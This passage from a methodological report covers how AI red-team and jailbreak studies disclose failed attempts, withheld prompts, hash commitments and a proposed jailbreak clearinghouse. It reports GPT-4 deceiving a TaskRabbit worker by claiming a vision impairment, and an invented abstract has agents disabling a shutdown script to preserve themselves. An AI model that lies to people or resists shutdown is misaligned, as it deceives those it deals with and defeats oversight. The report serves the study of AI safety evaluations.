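| Broad description of the scenario and of what counts as a hit | L0 | Readers need it to interpret the rate |
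| Prompts of 82 variants with no hits | L1 | Most of the text is harmless, but some wording might work on another model |
| Prompts of ten other variants with no hits, chosen at random | L3 | The team wants to use them in later tests |
| Prompts of the 18 variants with hits | L2 | Other researchers need them to replicate the result |
| Reasons for each change between variants | L2 | They show how to improve a prompt that fails |
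| Dangerous passages in the model's answers | L3 | Replicators can check the result without them |

The last row fits the ladder poorly because the ladder has no level for material that nobody should ever release. A prompt may become harmless once the developer fixes the model, but dangerous biological information stays dangerous. For such information, the team should say it doesn't expect to meet the condition for release, rather than set a date it plans to keep postponing.

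The public log entry could read:

> We have withheld the prompts of 18 of our 120 variants, and our reasons for each change between variants, because they could help someone obtain dangerous biological information. These 18 variants produced all 47 hits. [Name], who is not connected with the study, has read them and confirmed the counts. Qualified researchers can request access from [contact]. We have removed the dangerous passages from the model's answers and don't expect to release them. We have also withheld ten variants with no hits, to keep them usable as a test, and will publish them by [date]. We will review the other restrictions on [date] or when the developer fixes the problem, whichever comes first. Signed: [names of the committee].

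An outsider might appeal the redactions in the 82 variants that had no hits, since wording that failed every time may not need to be hidden. The team would then have to explain which phrases it removed and why they might work elsewhere.

### When a hazard becomes an excuse

The case for withholding is strongest when a fix takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't repair the cryptographic weaknesses with a software update because the problem lies in the underlying mathematics. Organizations have to move to different standards, and the two companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. If they had published their methods in December, attackers could have used them in the meantime. Withholding too much is easier to correct than publishing too much, since a team can still release a withheld file later.

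The companies consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, which is a form of outside review. But their statement gives no date or condition for releasing the rest and names no individuals responsible for the decision, so it would not meet ECAISA's requirements for a delayed release.

Navaie worries that without a formal procedure, the exception for hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity". For example, suppose the developer had run the laboratory-assistant search to show that its model was safe, left out the 18 variants with hits as too dangerous to discuss, and described the rest as the whole search. It could then have reported no hits in 920 runs, which by the rule of three suggests a rate below about 0.3%. The actual rate across the search was 47 in 1,100, or 4.3%.

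Companies have reasons to do this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished standards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could help people sue the developer.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The danger is nearly always in the prompts, the answers and the reasons for each change, and a team can withhold these without dishonestly leaving variants out of the count. ECAISA seems to allow for this, since the ladder belongs to its rules on sharing materials and not to its separate duty to report failures and null results. A team that withholds material as hazardous should therefore still report how many variants it withheld and how many hits they produced.

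### What a hash can and cannot prove

With a *cryptographic hash*, the digital fingerprint mentioned earlier, readers of the public log entry don't have to trust the team not to edit the withheld files later. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash.

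The team can use it as follows:

1. Save the log in its final form and compute its hash.
2. Publish the hash somewhere that records the date independently, such as a public registry.
3. Keep an exact copy of the file. Even an extra space would change the hash.
4. When the team releases the log or shows it to a vetted reader, that person computes the hash again. If it matches the published one, the file is unchanged.

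Hashing each variant separately works better than hashing the whole log, because the team can then reveal the harmless variants and keep the others sealed. If an entry is short and predictable, such as a variant number and a hit count, an outsider could hash every plausible combination until one matches. To prevent this, the team can add a long random string to each entry before hashing it, then reveal the string along with the entry.

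Anthropic's dashboard uses this method and has 7,349 hashes in its public ledger. According to *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026), an entry at first shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings after it tells the software's maintainers about the finding, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. It never removes a hash, and it marks the entries for findings that it has withdrawn or found to be duplicates. A team could follow the same rule for its search history, so that readers would notice if it revealed the uneventful variants and left the others sealed for years.

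A hash doesn't show that the file was honest or complete. Carlini and colleagues, who published hashes of flaws they couldn't yet describe, point out that the files behind them could be empty. A team could also leave 50 variants out of the log before hashing it, or invent some uneventful ones to lower the overall rate. A reader who wants proof of timing would need a date from a third party. Anthropic, for example, states that the commitment dates in its ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the date when it computed or first listed the hash.

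Publishing a hash doesn't oblige the team to reveal the file, so the team should commit to a deadline for releasing it. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. If the material is too dangerous to release, a vetted outsider can read the sealed log, check it against the hash, and confirm that its totals match the published table.

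### The proposed clearinghouse for jailbreak reports

An ECAISA committee reviews one team's decisions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a permanent, independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, because researchers who find one often have no safe way to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to weapons, but participants must sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss even jailbreaks that it has already fixed, unless it gives permission. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. (Anthropic now also runs a program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that requires no such agreement.)

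Researchers who plan to publish a search history should read these terms before they start. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications, which could well include the number of failed attempts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want such agreements to cover only full prompts and harmful outputs, and to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. Under their proposal, a researcher could publish a flow diagram.

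The clearinghouse would accept reports all year and grade them by one standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and developers would have a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. It would then help the researcher publish, pay a reward, and release statistics for each model. The plan is modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

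| | ECAISA committee | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The lead researcher and at least two others | An independent organization |
| What it handles | Anything a study withholds | Jailbreaks that researchers and users report |
| When secrecy ends | On a date or condition the committee sets, and can extend | When a limited embargo ends |
| What the public sees | The categories withheld and who approved it | How many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long fixes took |
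| Failed attempts | Authors must still report them under a separate principle | The proposal doesn't ask for them |

The last row describes a weakness in the clearinghouse plan. If one model had ten reported jailbreaks and another had two, the first might be less secure, or five times as many people might have tried to break it. The statistics would be much easier to interpret if the clearinghouse asked everyone who submits a report roughly how many attempts they made and how many failed. People who tried and found nothing would still have no reason to report unless the clearinghouse invited them to.

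A clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and hostile governments would want to steal. Because developers would pay for the rewards, the clearinghouse would need protection from pressure to grade leniently. An ECAISA committee avoids both problems because it looks after only one study's material and needs no money from developers, but it can't warn every affected company at once. The laboratory-assistant team could use both, sending its 18 working prompts to the clearinghouse and publishing its counts immediately.

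## Judging a report when the history is partial or missing

Most published demonstrations come without a sealed log, a flow diagram or a count of failed attempts. A reader has a paper or a blog post, perhaps the final prompt, and often a headline that somebody else wrote. That is usually enough to decide which claim the evidence supports, though it may be weaker than the one in the title.

### A procedure for reviewers

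1. Write down the claim in one sentence. Take it from the title and abstract, because those are what people will repeat. Decide whether it says that a behavior can occur, how often it occurs, which model is worse, what causes it, or that it doesn't happen.
2. Look for the number of variants and runs the authors tried. Check the appendices, the code and the authors' own posts as well as the paper. Lynch's "hundreds of prompts", for example, came from a social media post.
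3. Look for exclusions, and check that the totals add up. Twelve models with 20 runs each should give 240 transcripts. If the authors published 231, ask what happened to the other nine.
4. Find out whether the authors measured the published rate after they had chosen the variant. If a paper reports eight hits in ten runs and doesn't mention a later measurement, those ten runs may be the reason the authors chose it.
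5. Mark the models that the authors used while tuning the scenario. A comparison between a marked model and an unmarked one is unfair, and a comparison between two unmarked ones is safer.
6. Write down the strongest claim that the evidence still supports, and compare it with the sentence from step 1.

Step 5 also applies to effort. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) complain that most papers on attacks report only the setting with the highest success rate, without showing how success depends on compute. They want researchers to hold either effort or success rate constant. If a team spent three weeks on one model and an afternoon on another, the difference in results may partly reflect the difference in effort.

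The table shows how much each gap in the history weakens three kinds of claim.

| Missing information | The behavior can occur | It occurs this often | One model does it more than another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of variants tried | Little effect | The rate may apply only to an unusual variant | Little effect if the authors tuned on neither model |
| Exclusions | Little effect | The rate could be too high or too low | Doubtful if one model lost more runs |
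| Fresh runs | Little effect if someone has checked the transcript | The rate is probably too high | Unfair to the model used in the search |
| Models used for tuning | Little effect | Readers can't tell which models' rates the tuning raised | Readers can't interpret the comparison |

A missing history doesn't show that a result is false. A reader can judge how much it matters by estimating how large a hidden search would have to be to produce the published figure by luck. Suppose a paper reports threats in 4 of 20 runs, and the reader suspects that the true rate is only 5% for every variant the team might have written. Any one variant has a 1.6% chance of producing at least four threats. A team that tried 44 variants would more likely than not find one that did, and a hidden search of that size is quite plausible. If the paper instead reports threats in 16 of 20 runs, the team would have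 needed more than 100 quadrillion variants for the same odds, so luck can't explain the result, though the variant may still be very unusual.

### The TaskRabbit story

In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* described tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that was checking whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. In one example, described in five bullet points, the model messages a TaskRabbit worker to get a CAPTCHA solved, and the worker asks, half joking, whether it is a robot. The model writes in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it is a robot and should make up an excuse. It tells the worker that it has a vision impairment, and the worker provides the answer.

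The story spread quickly. Joseph Cox retold it in Vice, and Summerfield and colleagues note that it later appeared in a New York Times article about how AI could destroy humanity. The AI Incident Database's *TaskRabbit worker* page lists the episode as an incident that harmed the worker and does not mention a researcher helping the model.

Summerfield and colleagues cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for their objection about the researcher's help. They also complain that the prompts and transcript aren't public, which is only partly right. *The TaskRabbit example*, by the ARC Evals team that ran the test, includes most of the transcript but withholds the exact wording of the prompts.

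According to this account, the prompt included a statement that the model couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and instructions to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service. It also included a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it, and a fake name, Mary Brown. A researcher acted as the web browser, carrying out the model's typed commands and describing each page in text.

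The worker opened the account, but the login page showed another CAPTCHA. The model proposed giving it to a copy of itself, which presumably couldn't have solved it either. The researcher replaced this step with one they wrote themselves, which pointed out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved one and, when a second appeared, asked whether the model was a robot.

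The lie came from the model. ARC Evals marks the reasoning step that the researcher wrote, and the excuse isn't part of it. The episode is therefore still an existence proof, since an early version of GPT-4 lied to a person to finish a task and nothing in the published text told it to lie. The fake name weakens this proof slightly because it gave the model a human identity to keep up, and the withheld wording could contain other hints.

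The transcript doesn't support the more dramatic reading, that GPT-4 thought of hiring someone and carried out the plan alone. The plan also failed, because the CAPTCHA timed out before the worker's second answer was submitted. Directly after the anecdote, OpenAI reports that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

OpenAI warned readers about selection twice in the system card, describing its examples as "cherry picked", but the warnings come eight and twelve pages before the anecdote. Someone who copies only the five bullet points omits the warnings.

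Neither account gives the number of runs. The most useful figures would be how many times a worker asked the model whether it was a robot and how many of those times it lied. If twelve workers asked, a single lie would make the published exchange a rare lapse, while twelve lies would mean the story deserved more attention than it got. Outsiders can't settle this by repeating the test, because they have neither the full prompt nor the early version of the model. ARC Evals later stopped helping agents that got stuck, and its researchers now alter an agent's behavior only to get past refusals.

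### Histories that mislead

A disclosed search history can also mislead readers, sometimes unintentionally. The table lists four ways this happens, each with a sign readers can look for and the most relevant safeguard in Navaie's ECAISA code.

| Problem | Sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The log starts late, after the early failures | Variant 1 is already long and polished, and already produces hits | Spot audits and hash manifests |
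| The authors count trivial rewordings as variants | The variants share the same names, events and order | Public corrections |
| Private trials stay out of the log | A decisive detail appears with no earlier variant leading up to it, or the authors mention more attempts elsewhere | Spot audits and independent verification |
| Boilerplate takes the place of a history | The statement has no numbers and would fit any paper | Required fields in red-team reports |

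In a spot audit, a conference or funder picks accepted papers at random and checks the released material against what the authors said they released. If it audits one paper in ten, an organization that publishes ten misleading papers has a 65% chance of facing at least one audit. But an auditor who opens only the released files wouldn't notice that a log started late. Asking for a record that the authors don't write themselves, such as the model provider's bill, would also help, though Navaie doesn't propose this. If the log lists 2,000 runs and the bill covers 9,000, the authors should be able to explain the difference. They may have used the same account for another project.

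A hash manifest, which lists a hash for each released file, would show whether a team quietly edited its log after someone criticized the paper, but not whether it left variants out of the log before releasing it. The team could narrow this gap by publishing a new hash of its log every week from the start of the search.

A public list of corrections is well suited to exposing trivial rewordings, because a reader can draw ten variants at random, compare them, and report, for example, that the "200 variants" cover only four situations. This works only if the authors have released the variants.

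Private trials are the hardest to detect. ECAISA's independent checks on randomly selected claims wouldn't uncover the hidden attempts, but they might show that the result holds only in the published scenario. The code also requires authors to disclose privileges that outsiders lack, such as special access to a model. Readers can then see how easily the team could have run a large search without recording it.

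One test for boilerplate is whether the statement could be false. "We tried 60 prompts" could be, but "we explored a range of prompts" is true of almost any study. The "cherry picked" warning in the GPT-4 system card is honest but has the same weakness because it gives no numbers. ECAISA requires red-team reports to state the threat considered, the limits on the attack, and what counted as success, and to include a public summary. It doesn't require the number of attempts, so a report could meet all these requirements without describing the search.

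Navaie concedes that a well-funded organization could still produce convincing but hollow paperwork. The safeguards aim to make that expensive and easier to notice.

### What a skeptical reader can test alone

A reader with the published prompt and access to the model can measure how unusual the authors' variant is, regardless of what they disclosed. The first step is to rerun that prompt on the same model version with the same settings.

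Small differences in setup can change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in several setups that a careful researcher might have chosen, varying details such as the formatting around each message and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% without a system prompt. The attack searched for new prompts in every setup, so the study did not test one fixed prompt across setups. The results are still a good reason to check the setup before accusing anyone.

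Chance alone can also produce a gap between the reported result and the reader's. Suppose the authors report 16 hits in 20 runs and the reader gets 11 in 20. If the true rate were the same both times, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight.

Next, the reader writes new variants that keep the supposed cause and change everything else, such as the company, the names and the order of events. The reader should finish writing all the variants and set the number of runs before seeing any results. A skeptic who keeps editing until the behavior disappears has run the same kind of search as the authors, in the opposite direction, and should disclose it.

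*SchemeArena* (2026), which tests when AI agents scheme, is a possible model for this step. It systematically varies the features of a scenario and separates what agents do unprompted from what they can do with guidance. GPT-4o simulates the tools in every condition, so a difference in hits doesn't come from a change of simulator. A reader can copy this without building working tools.

The reader can run 20 new variants and the published one the same number of times each. If the published variant were no different in kind from the others, it would have a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of scoring highest. If it does score highest, either the authors found an unusual variant or the reader wrote weak ones. To guard against weak variants, the reader can ask someone who believes the result to write half of them.

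Scores also change when nobody has tuned anything. In July 2026 a small team on an AI safety training course took seven prompts from three evaluations of honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model rewrote the prompts in 26 ways meant to preserve their meaning, from typos to changes of tone. The team tested 14 models, running each original prompt 20 times and each rewrite four times.

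In the sycophancy evaluation, rewriting the prompt changed nearly every model's score by more than repeating the original did. The pattern was less clear in the other two evaluations. The team found no consistent sign that deeper changes mattered more than typos or that stronger models were steadier, though it had expected both. The only kind of rewrite that stood out was presenting the request as hypothetical. This consistently raised sycophancy, especially in weaker models, though a few Llama models accounted for much of that difference.

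These results are rough because each rate comes from four runs with a yes-or-no score, so a single run changes it by 25 percentage points. Many scores were also close to the minimum or maximum and had little room to move in one direction. The team calls its data noisy and worries that singling out the hypothetical rewrites is itself cherry-picking. Still, a reader who tries one new variant and gets a much lower rate learns very little about whether the authors tuned theirs. The project took about 100 hours of work and the final tests cost roughly $80, so many reviewers could run a similar check.

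### An abstract, line by line

The following abstract is invented, with numbers added to its sentences.

> (1) AI agents will sabotage their own shutdown. (2) We placed four leading models in a realistic office scenario, which we refined over several weeks using Model A. (3) Model A disabled the shutdown script in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 6 of 20 for Model B and none for Models C and D. (4) When we removed the email announcing the shutdown, Model A's rate fell to 5%, which shows that it was trying to preserve itself. (5) The results were robust across 50 prompt variations. (6) We release the final prompt and the transcripts of all reported runs.

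1. This is a claim about AI agents in general, but the evidence comes from one scenario, in which two of the four models never did it. "Some AI agents can sabotage their own shutdown" would be accurate if the transcripts hold up.
2. The authors deserve credit for naming the model they tuned on. "Several weeks" isn't a number of variants, though, and they don't say who judged the scenario realistic.
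3. Luck can't plausibly explain 17 of 20. If these are fresh runs, which the abstract doesn't say, the 95% Wilson interval is 64% to 95% for this variant. Comparing Model A with the others is unfair because of the tuning. Model B against Model C is a better comparison, and if the two were equally prone to sabotage, a gap of six hits to none would appear only about one time in 50. The zeros don't show that C and D are safe, since nobody looked for a version that would make them fail.
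4. The authors tuned the scenario with the email in place, so many other changes might have lowered the rate as well. Without the email, Model A may also have had no reason to notice the script. A reviewer should ask for the same test in scenarios that the authors didn't tune.
5. "Robust" could mean that the rate stayed above 80% or that it never reached zero. The authors should give the range, say whether they wrote the variations before seeing results, and say whether they dropped any. Fifty rewordings of one email would show only that the exact wording doesn't matter.
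6. Releasing the prompt lets anyone rerun the scenario and write new versions. But "all reported runs" leaves out the weeks of refinement, so the release may contain none of the search.

A reviewer could ask the authors how many variants they tried and suggest a new opening: "In a scenario that we tuned on Model A, two of four models disabled a shutdown script, Model A in 17 of 20 runs and Model B in 6."
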